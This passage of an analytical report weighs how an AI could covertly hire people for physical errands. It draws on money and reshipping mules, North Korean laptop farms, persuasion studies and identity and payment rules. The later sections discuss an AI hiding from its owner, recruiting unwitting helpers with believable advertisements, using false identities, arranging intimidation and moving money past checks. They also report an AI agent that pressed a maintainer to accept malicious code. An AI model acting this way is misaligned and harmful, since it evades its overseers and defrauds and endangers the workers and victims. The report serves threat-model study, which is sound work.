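Language models have since made convincing answers much easier to produce. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise abstracts of medical papers, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them used a language model to do it. An AI that pays a person for human judgement may therefore be paying extra for another AI's answer. This is one reason for a requester to want evidence that a person physically did the task, and it is consistent with the heavy demands for photographs and video on RentAHuman.

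Combining several workers' answers often helps. In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label short texts. They found that it took an average of four ordinary workers per headline to match one expert at judging the emotion in headlines.

These are all desk tasks, and I wouldn't apply the percentages to physical work. A worker saves more time by faking a trip across town to photograph a shop than by typing a bad comment. But physical jobs are also more likely to fail through no fault of the worker, because of rain, a locked gate or a missing part. The desk studies suggest that a failure rate of one in ten is not absurdly high or low.

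### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which a worker gets right 90% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the whole. If the steps succeed or fail independently, all ten go right with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

An organiser whose workers are right nine times out of ten therefore finishes about one project in three.

One remedy is to hire three people for each step and go with the majority. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

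0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

The chance of finishing all ten steps is then 0.972¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. That is more than double the earlier chance, but the project now takes 30 hires and costs three times as much in wages.

The 75% figure holds only if the three workers make their mistakes independently, which they won't if the instructions are wrong. Three painters sent to the wrong address will all paint the wrong wall. Suppose half of the failures come from a bad instruction that misleads all three workers in the same way. The chance of finishing then drops to about 55%, and hiring five or seven people for each step won't raise it much. Luna's and Mona's worst orders were mistakes of this kind, made by the manager.

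Checking work and having it redone if it fails is usually a better use of money than voting. Suppose the agent has each step redone until it passes the check from the earlier example, which catches 80% of bad work and wrongly rejects 5% of good work. Then 97.7% of the work it accepts is right, and all ten steps come out right about 79% of the time. This takes between 11 and 12 hires on average, compared with 30 for voting.

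| Method | Chance that all ten steps are right | Average number of hires |
|---|---|---|
| One worker per step | 35% | 10 |
| Three workers per step, majority vote | 75% | 30 |
| Three workers per step, half of failures from shared bad instructions | 55% | 30 |
| One worker per step, imperfect check, redo if rejected | 79% | 11–12 |

The table leaves out the cost of checking, which is low for a photograph and high for an engineer's visit. It still suggests that an AI would gain more from getting better at recognising bad work than from hiring more people. The last row should improve as AI models get better at interpreting video, even if the workers stay the same. But checking can't catch a bad instruction if the agent compares the work with the same mistaken plan.

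### Work that can't be done three times

Voting works well for questions, because three people can look at the same shopfront and each say whether it is open. It works much less well for physical work, because three electricians can't each wire the same cabinet. The requester would have to buy three cabinets and choose the best one. Buying duplicates may be reasonable for a $10 bracket, but not for a roof.

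Redoing the work has limits too. Some steps use up the material, like cutting a worktop or pouring concrete, so a bad cut in the only slab means buying another. Other work has to be done at a set time. After the employee arrived 91 minutes late, hiring more workers could not have made Andon Market open on time.

For steps like these, the agent has to check before the worker acts. It can ask the worker to mark where the holes will go and send a picture, then get a second opinion on the marks before anyone drills. It can keep a spare worker on call for the opening shift. To do this, it has to know which mistakes can't be undone, and people often learn that by ruining something. The laser builders had trouble putting this sort of craft knowledge into words.

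An AI can also avoid some difficult steps by ordering kits. The manufacturer has already cut and drilled the parts in a factory with its own inspectors, so the worker on site only has to join them. Bengt's gym was probably a job of this kind, where a worker who puts a bolt in the wrong hole can take it out again.

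## Will workers notice or refuse? The evidence of money mules and reshipping mules

Vadim, who assembled the gym for Bengt, had no reason to wonder what it was for. A requester with something to hide needs workers who won't wonder about the purpose of a job, or who will do it anyway. Criminals have been finding such people online since at least 2004, when the US Postal Service published a report on the practice. Their schemes offer some of the best evidence on how people behave when a stranger hires them and misrepresents the job.

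### Two jobs from an advertisement

A mule passes on stolen money or goods, knowingly or not, for the criminals who recruited them. A money mule typically answers an advertisement for work from home. The mule receives money in their own bank account, keeps a commission and sends the rest on as the employer directs. The British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, warns in *Firms crack down on money mules but need to do more* that no legitimate company asks people to move its money through their own accounts.

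A reshipping mule receives parcels at home, repacks them and posts them on, usually abroad. The parcels contain goods, often phones or cameras, that thieves bought with stolen card details. A money mule supplies a bank account in a real person's name, and a reshipping mule supplies a home address that can receive parcels. A distant thief lacks both, as does an AI without a body.

Some mules never apply for a job. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* describes people who began forwarding money because they believed a romance or lottery scammer's story. LBC's *Rise in middle-aged money mules* reports that others think they are doing a favour for somebody who can't use their own account.

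### Why people take the job and keep doing it

Recruiters look for people who need money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Arrest 1800 in Major Money Laundering Crackdown* describes many mules as students, immigrants or people in financial trouble, and reports that recruitment surged when many people lost their jobs because of the pandemic. Around six in ten British mules are under 30, according to a police estimate in Professional Security's *Rise in suspected mule accounts*. The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026) cites a banking industry survey which found that recruiters had approached almost half of young adults in Ireland. A significant share of people aged 18 to 34 said they would consider letting others use their account.

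Need is only part of the explanation. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) lists the ten American states with the most reshipping mules per resident and suggests that recruiters might be targeting the unemployed. But unemployment was above the national average in only six of the ten, barely more than would be expected by chance.

Workers are less likely to notice that something is wrong, or to refuse, when the employer seems plausible. The reshipping sites that Hao and colleagues studied looked like those of real parcel-handling firms. They asked applicants for copies of passports, driving licences and employment records, as a real employer might, and one promised a salary of $2,500 a month. The work also came in small steps, none of which looked like a crime. The mule opened a box, photographed the contents, repacked it and took it to the post office.

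Many mules seem not to have asked much about the business. One, whose messages the researchers quote, asked on day 2 when the first pay would arrive. On day 30 the mule asked what time on Monday to expect it, then kept posting parcels. When the mule asked again on day 35, the operator said to send off everything that was left in order to get paid. The mule asked again on day 36 and got no reply. The quoted messages include no question about why a company would send new electronics to a private house before exporting them.

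Mules also became more suspicious when post office clerks asked where they had got their shipping labels. The operators fined their customers up to $1,000 for labels bought with stolen cards, because those labels were more likely to cause trouble at the post office. An AI could give a worker a good cover story, but a clerk's questions could still make the worker suspicious.

Some recruiters control people instead of offering them a job. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a group that allegedly brought women from war-torn parts of Ukraine to Spain, accompanied them while they opened bank accounts, and sent them home soon afterwards. Police identified 55 victims. The case is poor evidence for what a remote employer could do, because the group had people in Spain to escort the women.

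### Thirty days without pay

Hao and colleagues worked with the FBI and the US Postal Inspection Service to analyse records from seven reshipping sites, covering parts of 2010 to 2015. The sites' operators recruited mules and rented them out to thieves who had stolen card details. Some operators charged a flat $50 to $70 per parcel, while others took a share of the goods' value, which could reach half for a laptop.

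The busiest site used 881 mules to handle 5,996 parcels in nine months, which is more than 20 parcels a day but only about seven per mule. It went through an average of 98 mules a month.

A second site's records show when mules started and stopped. Mules usually received their first parcel within days of signing up, and the site stopped using them after about 30 days. Hao and colleagues think the operators deliberately dropped people just before their first monthly pay was due. They found no message on any site showing that a mule had received any money. The mules had also handed over enough personal documents for someone to open accounts in their names, and some faced investigation for helping with fraud.

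The mules were not always reliable either. If one kept the goods, the operator offered the customer free shipping on the next parcel or up to 15% of the item's value. The operator probably needed this policy because mules stole fairly often.

The researchers put a single site's annual revenue at between $1.8 million and $7.3 million. Their estimate for all reshipping fraud, $1.8 billion a year, is much less secure. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals: catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here the two "catches" were 761 cardholders defrauded through one site and 3,569 defrauded through another over the same seven months. Three names appeared in both, which gives

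761 × 3,569 ÷ 3 ≈ 905,000 victims in seven months,

or about 1.55 million a year, with an average loss of $1,157 each. If there had been six matches instead of three, the estimate would have halved. It would also be too high if the two sites' customers got their card numbers from different sources, because fewer names would then overlap.

### Plenty of passwords, too few mules

In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argue that fraudsters find it harder to get mules than to steal passwords. They reason from American banking rules, which require the bank to reimburse the victim of a stolen password. Suppose a thief uses one to move $100 to a mule, who keeps $10 and forwards $90 by a transfer that can't be reversed. When the fraud is discovered, the bank takes the $100 back from the mule to repay the victim. The mule loses the $90 that the thief gained,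 so the thief has in effect robbed the mule, or the mule's bank if the mule can't pay.

A stolen password is therefore worth little without someone to receive the money. In their follow-up, *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley compare the supply of stolen passwords with the supply of mules. Investigators found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days on one network of hijacked computers, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handled only one transfer. If each mule handled one transfer, using all the passwords from this network would take about 300,000 mules a year.

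They also point out that criminals offered account details for sale at 5% of the account's value or less, and argue that nobody would sell so cheaply if emptying the account were easy. I find this less convincing than the comparison of supplies. These were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley themselves note that no published study had observed a completed sale. Their earlier work also attributes low prices to the large number of sellers who are cheats. The high fees on reshipping sites are better support, because thieves there give up as much as half the value of the goods to use a stranger's address.

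An AI could relieve part of this shortage. Florêncio and Herley call managing mules a hard problem, perhaps harder than stealing passwords, partly because a mule trusted with a large sum may decide to keep it. One of the reshipping sites left behind 11,596 messages from a single year, covering support for both mules and customers. An AI would easily handle that volume. It could do much less to stop banks from quickly freezing accounts that receive stolen money.

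### How many mules, and how many knew

Mules may be scarce compared with stolen passwords, but they are numerous. The 35 British financial firms that the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed closed the accounts of 238,396 suspected mules in 2025, up from 184,935 in 2023. The regulator cautions that the rise may reflect more customers or better detection. A closure shows only that the firm was suspicious. Customers aged 26 to 39 accounted for 91,073 of the closures, and those aged 25 or under for 85,425. Closures among people in their forties rose by 45% in a year.

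European police work with Europol and the banks on a recurring campaign against mules. The table gives the results that the European Banking Federation, the banks' trade body, published in a 2021 press release, in *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and in *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

| Year of operation | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | People arrested |
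|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

These numbers depend on how hard the police looked and for how long, so they don't show whether the practice is growing. They do suggest that most identified mules are not arrested during the campaign. In 2022, which had the highest arrest rate of the three years, police made 28 arrests for every 100 mules identified, and some of those arrested may have been recruiters.

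American authorities prosecute an even smaller share. In the 2024 campaign they acted against more than 3,000 mules, sending about 2,970 warning letters and charging just over 20 people with knowingly moving the proceeds of fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice meant the letters for people who might not have known they were helping fraudsters. But sending a letter is also much easier than proving in court what somebody knew, so these figures don't show that 99% of the mules were innocent.

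None of these counts separates mules who were deceived from those who knew what they were doing, and mules who are caught have good reason to say they knew nothing. LBC says that mules are often not "fully aware" of what is happening, and that phrase probably fits many of them. A mule who notices that the job is odd, but needs the money and would rather not find out more, is nearly as useful to a covert requester as one who suspects nothing, at least until the authorities write to them.

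Some tasks are much harder to mistake for honest work. The FBI has warned that investment fraudsters now send couriers to collect cash from victims' homes, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto scammers are sending couriers to victims' homes to collect cash* (2026). What those couriers believed is unclear. But in a New Jersey case from the 2024 campaign, prosecutors alleged that five couriers often gave elderly victims false names and fake receipts. In a Missouri case, prosecutors alleged that one man recruited college students as couriers while two others gave them assignments, instructions and pay. So some people will do risky, face-to-face work for a criminal employer, though the Missouri couriers had human managers.

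### What the mules' work was like

This record shows that thousands of strangers will do physical errands for an employer they have never met, which is encouraging for an AI that wants to hire people covertly. But the errands were simple, and every parcel was much like the last, so a new mule could take over without knowing anything about the previous one. A builder who takes over from another, however, has to find out where the pipes run. A nine-month building project that lost its whole crew every 30 days would need nine crews, and each new crew would have to learn what the one before had done.

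Some of that turnover was the operators' choice. An AI willing to pay the promised $2,500 a month could presumably keep many workers longer. Money mules would be harder to keep, because they are no use once their accounts are frozen, even if they want to keep working.

Mules are also easy to trace, because the scheme depends on their real names and addresses. Finding the organisers is harder. At least 85% of the reshipped parcels on the three sites with destination records went to Moscow and its surroundings, beyond the reach of American police. But some organisers do get caught. Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, reported that authorities had broken up a Romanian group that recruited hundreds of mules and made an estimated €3 million or more. They took measures against 13 suspects in Romania and made seven arrests in Britain.

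A covert project that robbed nobody would probably come to light more slowly than these cases suggest. Mule schemes have victims, who notice strange charges or missing money and call the bank. Paying someone to collect a parcel of lawfully bought machine parts would prompt no such complaint. Exposure would then depend more on whether the workers, or people they met, found the job suspicious.

### A maintainer who refused

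There is much less evidence about workers who deal with an AI. The TaskRabbit worker who helped GPT-4 half suspected that the customer was a program, and Vadim guessed that Bengt was one, but neither refused the work, which did not obviously harm them or anyone else.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a refusal. An AI agent using false identities pressed a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program, to accept malicious code, but he rejected it.

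A maintainer is well placed to refuse, because he can read what he is asked to accept and his job is to judge it. A reshipping mule who opens a box sees an ordinary phone, with no sign that someone bought it with a stolen card. This is only one case, but it suggests that compartmentation works better when the harm lies outside the worker's part of the job, and that a false identity is less useful when the worker can find the harm by inspecting the work.

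### Persuading donors and persuading accomplices

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result measured gifts of real money rather than opinions on a questionnaire. The findings support the claim that an AI could be better than a human organiser at talking people into things.

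But giving to charity is legal and usually quick, and most people approve of it. Someone who agrees to move stolen money has to keep agreeing, sometimes for weeks, while friends, bank staff and post office clerks ask questions. They may also lose their bank account or face prosecution. Persuading someone to donate when they already half wanted to doesn't show that the same skill would overcome fear of the police.

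The mule cases suggest that a requester often doesn't need to overcome that fear. Many mules acted against their own interests because they misunderstood the job, so no one had to persuade them that the risk was worth taking. An AI's skill with words might therefore be more dangerous in writing a believable job advertisement than in arguing with someone who understands the job.

Persuasion could also reduce the number of people an AI has to approach. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to an openly criminal errand and one in 100 would report the request to the police or the platform. To recruit 30 people, the AI would have to ask 30,000, and about 300 of them would report it. If the threefold advantage in raising donations carried over in full, which seems unlikely, the AI would have to ask only 10,000 people, but about 100 of them would still report it.

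## Can a remote party work under a false identity? North Korea's IT workers and their helpers

Reshipping mules typically lasted about a month, but some Americans have helped North Korea's IT workers for years. United Nations sanctions forbid member states to give North Koreans work permits, so North Korea's government has trained thousands of IT workers to take remote jobs under other people's names, many of them at American companies. These workers can do whatever the job requires on a computer, but they aren't in the country where they claim to live. An AI without a body would have much the same problem.

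### A laptop in someone else's house

American prosecutors describe schemes in which workers abroad, many of them in China, apply for remote jobs as real Americans whose identities they have stolen, bought or borrowed. A company that hires one of them posts a laptop to the new employee's supposed home. A facilitator who lives there keeps the laptop switched on and online so that the worker can use it from abroad. Investigators call a house that holds such laptops a laptop farm.

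The facilitator seems to do much less than the programmer, but the scheme needs both. The job is done entirely on a computer, but getting it takes a few physical steps. The employer's laptop has to be delivered to an American address, and some employers ask for a drug test. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by three men in Georgia who had lent their identities to workers they knew were abroad and had hosted the laptops. Two of them also took drug tests for the workers, and one of those two was on active duty in the US Army.

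Some facilitators also supply a company. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both of New Jersey, set up firms that made the workers look like staff of an American business. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the firms had no employees or operations, but their accounts received millions of dollars from deceived employers. A growing number of staffing agencies also vouch for these workers unknowingly, according to a security researcher quoted in Lyngaas (2026), *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*.

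All this help costs little compared with what the schemes bring in. The Wangs and four other American facilitators received nearly $700,000 from a scheme that brought in more than $5 million, or about 14%. The three men in Georgia got at least $59,000 of $1.28 million, under 5%. By contrast, thieves who used reshipping sites sometimes gave up half the value of a laptop to use a stranger's address. Facilitators probably take a smaller share because each laptop they keep can bring in a salary every month, whereas a stolen laptop can be sold only once.

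### Christina Chapman's house

The best-documented laptop farm belonged to Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a major television network, a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer. The scheme also defrauded two foreign companies. The workers used 68 stolen identities, so they used each one at four or five companies on average.

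Chapman kept the companies' laptops at home, with notes showing which company and identity each one belonged to. She sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She also received the workers' wages, as payroll cheques or direct deposits into her bank accounts, and forwarded money overseas. Much of the income appeared in tax records under the names of the people whose identities the workers had used.

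The scheme brought in more than $17 million. It had less success with the American government, where the workers tried to get jobs at two agencies and generally failed. (Others have since done better. Alger (2026), in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating*, reports that an unnamed federal agency had one on its staff.)

Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from Chapman's house in October 2023. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison, followed by three years of supervision. He also ordered her to give up about $284,000 that was to be paid to the North Koreans, and to pay $176,850, which Fortune (2025) reports she had charged for her help. The $176,850 is about 1% of what the scheme brought in.

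### From one house to more than forty

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. The total seems to combine 21 searches that month with eight from October 2024, when investigators acted against the Wangs' network. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas in a single week in September 2026.

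| Search | Homes or other premises | Devices seized | Average per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's house, October 2023 | 1 | more than 90 | more than 90 |
| The Wangs' network, October 2024 | 8 | more than 70 | about 9 |
| Fourteen states, June 2025 | 21 | about 137 | 6 or 7 |
| Texas, September 2026 | more than 40 | 187 | fewer than 5 |

The table can't prove a trend, because Chapman's case was one of the largest and some of the counts include devices other than laptops. But it fits the FBI's warning in *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) that the workers now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that one raid does less damage.

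Splitting a laptop farm into smaller ones raises the chance that investigators find at least one. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding any given farm in a year. If a worker team moves its 90 laptops from one house to 18, the chance rises from 5% to about 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸). That matters little if each facilitator knows nothing about the others, but a great deal if they all answer to one local manager, as at least five did to Kejia Wang.

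Courts have given some facilitators long prison sentences. In April 2026 a judge sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years and Zhenxing Wang to more than seven and a half. Two other men received 18 months each for running smaller laptop farms, according to ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms*. They were the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

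In Texas, however, agents only warned facilitators during the sweep and arrested none. This was partly because the FBI wanted to break up the network quickly rather than wait for charges, an FBI official told Volz in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. Researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

### Long schemes, short jobs

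Several of these schemes ran for years before anyone stopped them. The Wangs' lasted from about 2021 to October 2024, and the Georgia men helped for just over three years. In a separate case, Erick Ntekereze Prince supplied workers to American companies through his own firm for about four years.

The individual jobs were probably much shorter. Chapman's scheme earned about $55,000 for each company it deceived. A scheme behind an Ohio indictment, which Volz describes, took more than $3 million from 70 companies, or about $43,000 each. The scheme Prince belonged to earned only about $15,000 per company. For a remote programmer earning $100,000 a year, these sums equal about two to seven months' pay. Some jobs may have been part-time, and some workers may have stayed for years while others left within weeks. The FBI reports that the workers go through bank accounts, addresses and online profiles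 unusually fast, because firms keep banning them.

Being fired often needn't hurt a party that only wants money, since it can apply for another job the next day. It would do more damage to a project that had to keep the same false identity, such as one that leased a building or employed a crew under that name.

### How many workers, and how much money

Outsiders can only estimate how large the scheme is. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* reports a UN panel's 2024 estimate that about 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 inside North Korea brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year. That is roughly $5,000 to $12,500 a month per worker.

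The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments, reported in *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that North Korean IT workers were in at least eight countries, including 1,000 to 1,500 in China. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) gives the team's estimate of typical earnings as $3,500 to $10,000 a month, which roughly agrees with the UN panel's total.

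Other official figures are harder to reconcile. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *N. Korea* (2024), the UN panel also put the earnings of overseas workers at $15,000 to $60,000 a month. Even at the bottom of that range, 3,000 workers would earn $540 million a year, close to the top of the panel's total, so the range can hardly describe a typical worker. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for 2024, which would be nearly $200,000 each for 4,000 workers. Either there are more workers than the panel thought, or they earn more, perhaps by holding several jobs at once, or the Treasury counted something the panel left out.

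Chapman's scheme, the Wangs' scheme, the Ohio scheme and those behind the November 2025 guilty pleas brought in a total of about $27 million over several years. The lowest estimate of what North Korea's IT workers bring in during a single year is about nine times that. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, most of the money came through facilitators and companies that don't appear in these cases. The known cases may therefore make such schemes look easier to catch than they are.

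### How investigators find them

Private security firms do much of the detecting. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, helped identify the Texas network. Its head of counter-adversary operations, Adam Meyers, told Volz that the company found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026, which he thought was only a small part of the total. The Record reported after Chapman's sentencing that neither security companies nor the authorities had said how many laptop farms they thought existed.

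Some workers attract attention by what they do after they are hired. ITPro mentions one who began loading malware as soon as he received his computer from the security company KnowBe4. According to an indictment in Georgia, two others stole virtual currency worth more than $900,000 from their employers. One of them had worked at his company for months, and on his recommendation it had hired another North Korean who was using a false name. A worker who does the job competently and steals nothing conspicuous gives the employer much less reason to ask questions, so the employer may never know that it was a victim.

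The FBI says that no single sign reliably identifies these workers, since much of what they do looks like ordinary remote work. It advises companies to look for several signs together and warns that aggressive checks can harm honest staff. Because fake workers are rare, even a fairly accurate check can flag mostly honest people. Suppose one remote hire in 1,000 is an impostor, and a check catches 90% of impostors but wrongly flags 1% of honest people. Among 10,000 hires, the check would catch nine of the ten impostors but also flag about 100 honest employees, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent.

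### What AI tools have added

Officials told Volz that the workers increasingly use AI to produce false résumés, photographs and videos, and to get through online interviews. ITPro reports that they also use voice-changing software to disguise their accents and AI to put their own faces into stolen identity documents. These tools help with the on-screen parts of the scheme and make it easier for one worker to apply for many jobs.

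AI tools have not removed the need for people. In the same notice of October 2026, the FBI reports that workers now pay Americans for a wider range of services, including appearing on camera, attending interviews and giving fingerprints. If AI could reliably impersonate an applicant on a live call, the workers would not need to pay someone to appear on camera. The FBI attributes the change partly to better detection by companies, so AI fakery may have worked better before employers learned to look for it, and may do so again as the tools improve. Even then, better video will not produce fingerprints or urine samples.

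Some of the workers also subcontract their jobs at Western companies to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary, and keep the difference. An AI that could program would have no use for this arrangement, but the arrangement shows that a hidden party can pass work to strangers who may not know who employs them.

### Where an AI would be better or worse off

Earning the money would be easier for an AI. It could work at night, write English like a native speaker and hold a hundred jobs at once, if it could program well enough. The number of helpers would then limit how many jobs it could hold. With fewer than five devices in each house, as in Texas, 1,000 company laptops would require more than 200 houses, each with a person willing to keep them. An AI with a willing owner could avoid this arrangement by selling its work openly under the owner's name. The North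 Koreans need false names because sanctions shut them out of the legal market, so the closest comparison is an AI that is hiding from its owner or working for someone who has reason to hide.

An AI is at a disadvantage on camera compared with a North Korean worker, who has a face and can answer unexpected questions live, even under a false name. The AI would have to generate a face or hire someone to appear. If the employer requires a fingerprint or drug test in America, both the AI and the worker need somebody else to provide it.

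State support is harder to replace. The government trains the workers, sends them abroad in teams and takes an estimated 85–90% of what they make. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes a team leader in Russia whose job, according to the US Treasury, was to monitor the workers and make sure they met their earnings targets. North Korea also has agents and money changers in several countries, and the eleven governments found that it had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from IT work or cryptocurrency thefts. An AI acting alone would have to find its own people to do this work. It could manage without a team leader, since copies of an AI may need less watching, but it would be harder to manage without the money changers.

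A state can also arrange meetings in person. Kejia Wang, who managed the American side of the Wangs' network, travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew to be from North Korea. Because he was not a stranger recruited entirely by message, we can learn little from his case about how far an AI could trust a manager it had never met.

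Ordinary facilitators are better evidence, because the workers recruit many of them online. The FBI describes advertisements for simple freelance jobs, aimed at Americans who are short of money and unlikely to ask questions. Meyers says that the work looks like easy cash at first, and that by the time the workers ask for more, the facilitators are "in too deep". Money mules also begin with small steps that look harmless. An AI could write the advertisements and keep up the correspondence at least as well as the workers do.

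An AI might even be able to hire people to put pressure on its other helpers. Greig quotes an FBI warning that the North Korean workers have paid Americans to turn up at companies, or at the homes of people running laptop farms, to intimidate the people there. So a party on another continent can sometimes arrange a threat in person, which makes lacking a body less of a handicap when a helper keeps the laptops. But the threat also creates a frightened witness with a good reason to call the police.

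Hosting laptops is a weak test of whether physical work can be directed remotely. Almost anyone can plug in a laptop, and the worker abroad finds out within minutes whether it is connected. If it isn't, the facilitator can try again. A facilitator who can host laptops for three years may not be able to do harder work, such as wiring a cabinet.

Facilitators are also the people the police can reach. The eight other defendants in the Wang case, six Chinese and two Taiwanese nationals, were still at large when the Wangs went to prison. Facilitators abroad can be caught too. Polish authorities arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to the workers, and sent him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

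Nobody can put an AI in prison, and punishing the people it pays may not deter it. But it has to run on somebody's computers, and it has no government to keep investigators away from them. A facilitator's seized laptops and payment records could lead investigators to the company that hosts the AI, and that company can switch it off without waiting for an extradition.

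## Do identity and payment rules stop anonymous hiring?

North Korea's IT workers need false identities because employers check the people they pay. A requester makes the payment instead of receiving it, and faces fewer legal requirements. The strictest identity rules apply to banks and other firms that hold or move money, and tax rules make platforms identify the people who earn through them. Few rules require anyone to identify a requester who offers $25 for a photograph of a shopfront.

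### Opening and funding an account

A requester usually starts by opening an account on a gig platform. Money-laundering laws generally don't treat an errand marketplace as a financial firm if it leaves the payments to a licensed financial firm, so the platform largely decides how closely to check its customers. It has less freedom with its workers. DAC7, an EU tax law, makes platforms collect the names, addresses and tax numbers of people who earn money through them, and report what they earn. It doesn't require this for customers, because they earn nothing from the errands they commission.

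The requester must then put money in the account, and the checks at this step are stricter. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal from the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency and four banking regulators, describes existing American law. A bank must verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, as far as is reasonable and practicable. It must also record details such as the person's name and address, and check the person against any government-supplied lists of suspected terrorists. Money transmitters, which send money for customers without being banks, don't have to run a full identification programme, but they must have procedures for verifying customers and collect identifying details for transfers above $3,000.

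When an AI uses a company's bank account, the bank normally has to identify the people who own or control the company. Since February 2026, banks have not had to repeat this every time the company opens another account, according to NASCUS's *FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters and Summaries*.

Identity checks link a name to an account, but they don't establish what each payment is for. After the account owner passes them, the bank may never learn that a program is choosing what to buy.

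### Who the stablecoin rules identify

RentAHuman can pay its workers in stablecoins. The main American law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, treats approved issuers as financial institutions and requires them to identify their account holders. Under the June 2026 proposal, an issuer would have to identify the customers it deals with directly, such as those who buy coins from it or cash them in. Someone who receives coins from another holder would not count as the issuer's customer.

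The regulators considered going further and requiring stablecoin issuers to identify everyone who ever holds their coins, but they called this nearly impossible and said it might cripple the industry, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Central banks don't know who holds their banknotes either, but stablecoin transfers, unlike cash payments, leave a public record.

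Issuers can also intervene after a transfer. National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) describes a separate April 2026 proposal that would require them to be able to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions. So a holder the issuer has never identified can still lose the money. The risk is serious for a project that takes months but small for an errand that ends the same afternoon.

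Most of these rules are not yet in force. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, along with the main rule for issuers supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. That rule leaves money laundering to other regulations, according to Legal 500's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026). In early November, Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed the customer identification requirements among the proposals. Two weeks later, Keely's *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (2026) reported that regulators had sent money-laundering standards to the White House for final approval. The April proposal gives issuers 12 months to prepare after the final rule, so if the final rule keeps that period, these duties won't apply before about the end of 2027. Until then, American issuers have the lighter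 duties of a money transmitter.

### Names that travel with the money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants financial firms to pass on the sender's and recipient's names when they transfer money, a practice known as the travel rule. The American version applies to transfers above $3,000. In 2020 regulators proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for international transfers, but they withdrew the plan on 6 November 2026, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026).

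A month earlier, FinCEN had dropped two other proposals. One would have made banks and money services businesses verify identities and keep records when customers dealt with wallets that no financial firm manages. The other would have made them report transactions that passed through mixers, services that obscure where money came from by pooling many people's payments. The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026) reports that existing duties stayed the same because neither proposal had taken effect.

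There were reasonable objections to all three rules. The wallet rule would have made firms collect details about private individuals they had no relationship with, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026). Coin Center, a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency users, objected that a $250 threshold would expose more ordinary payments to warrantless surveillance. FinCEN accepted that the mixing rule might deter lawful activity but still believes criminals use mixers to hinder investigations.

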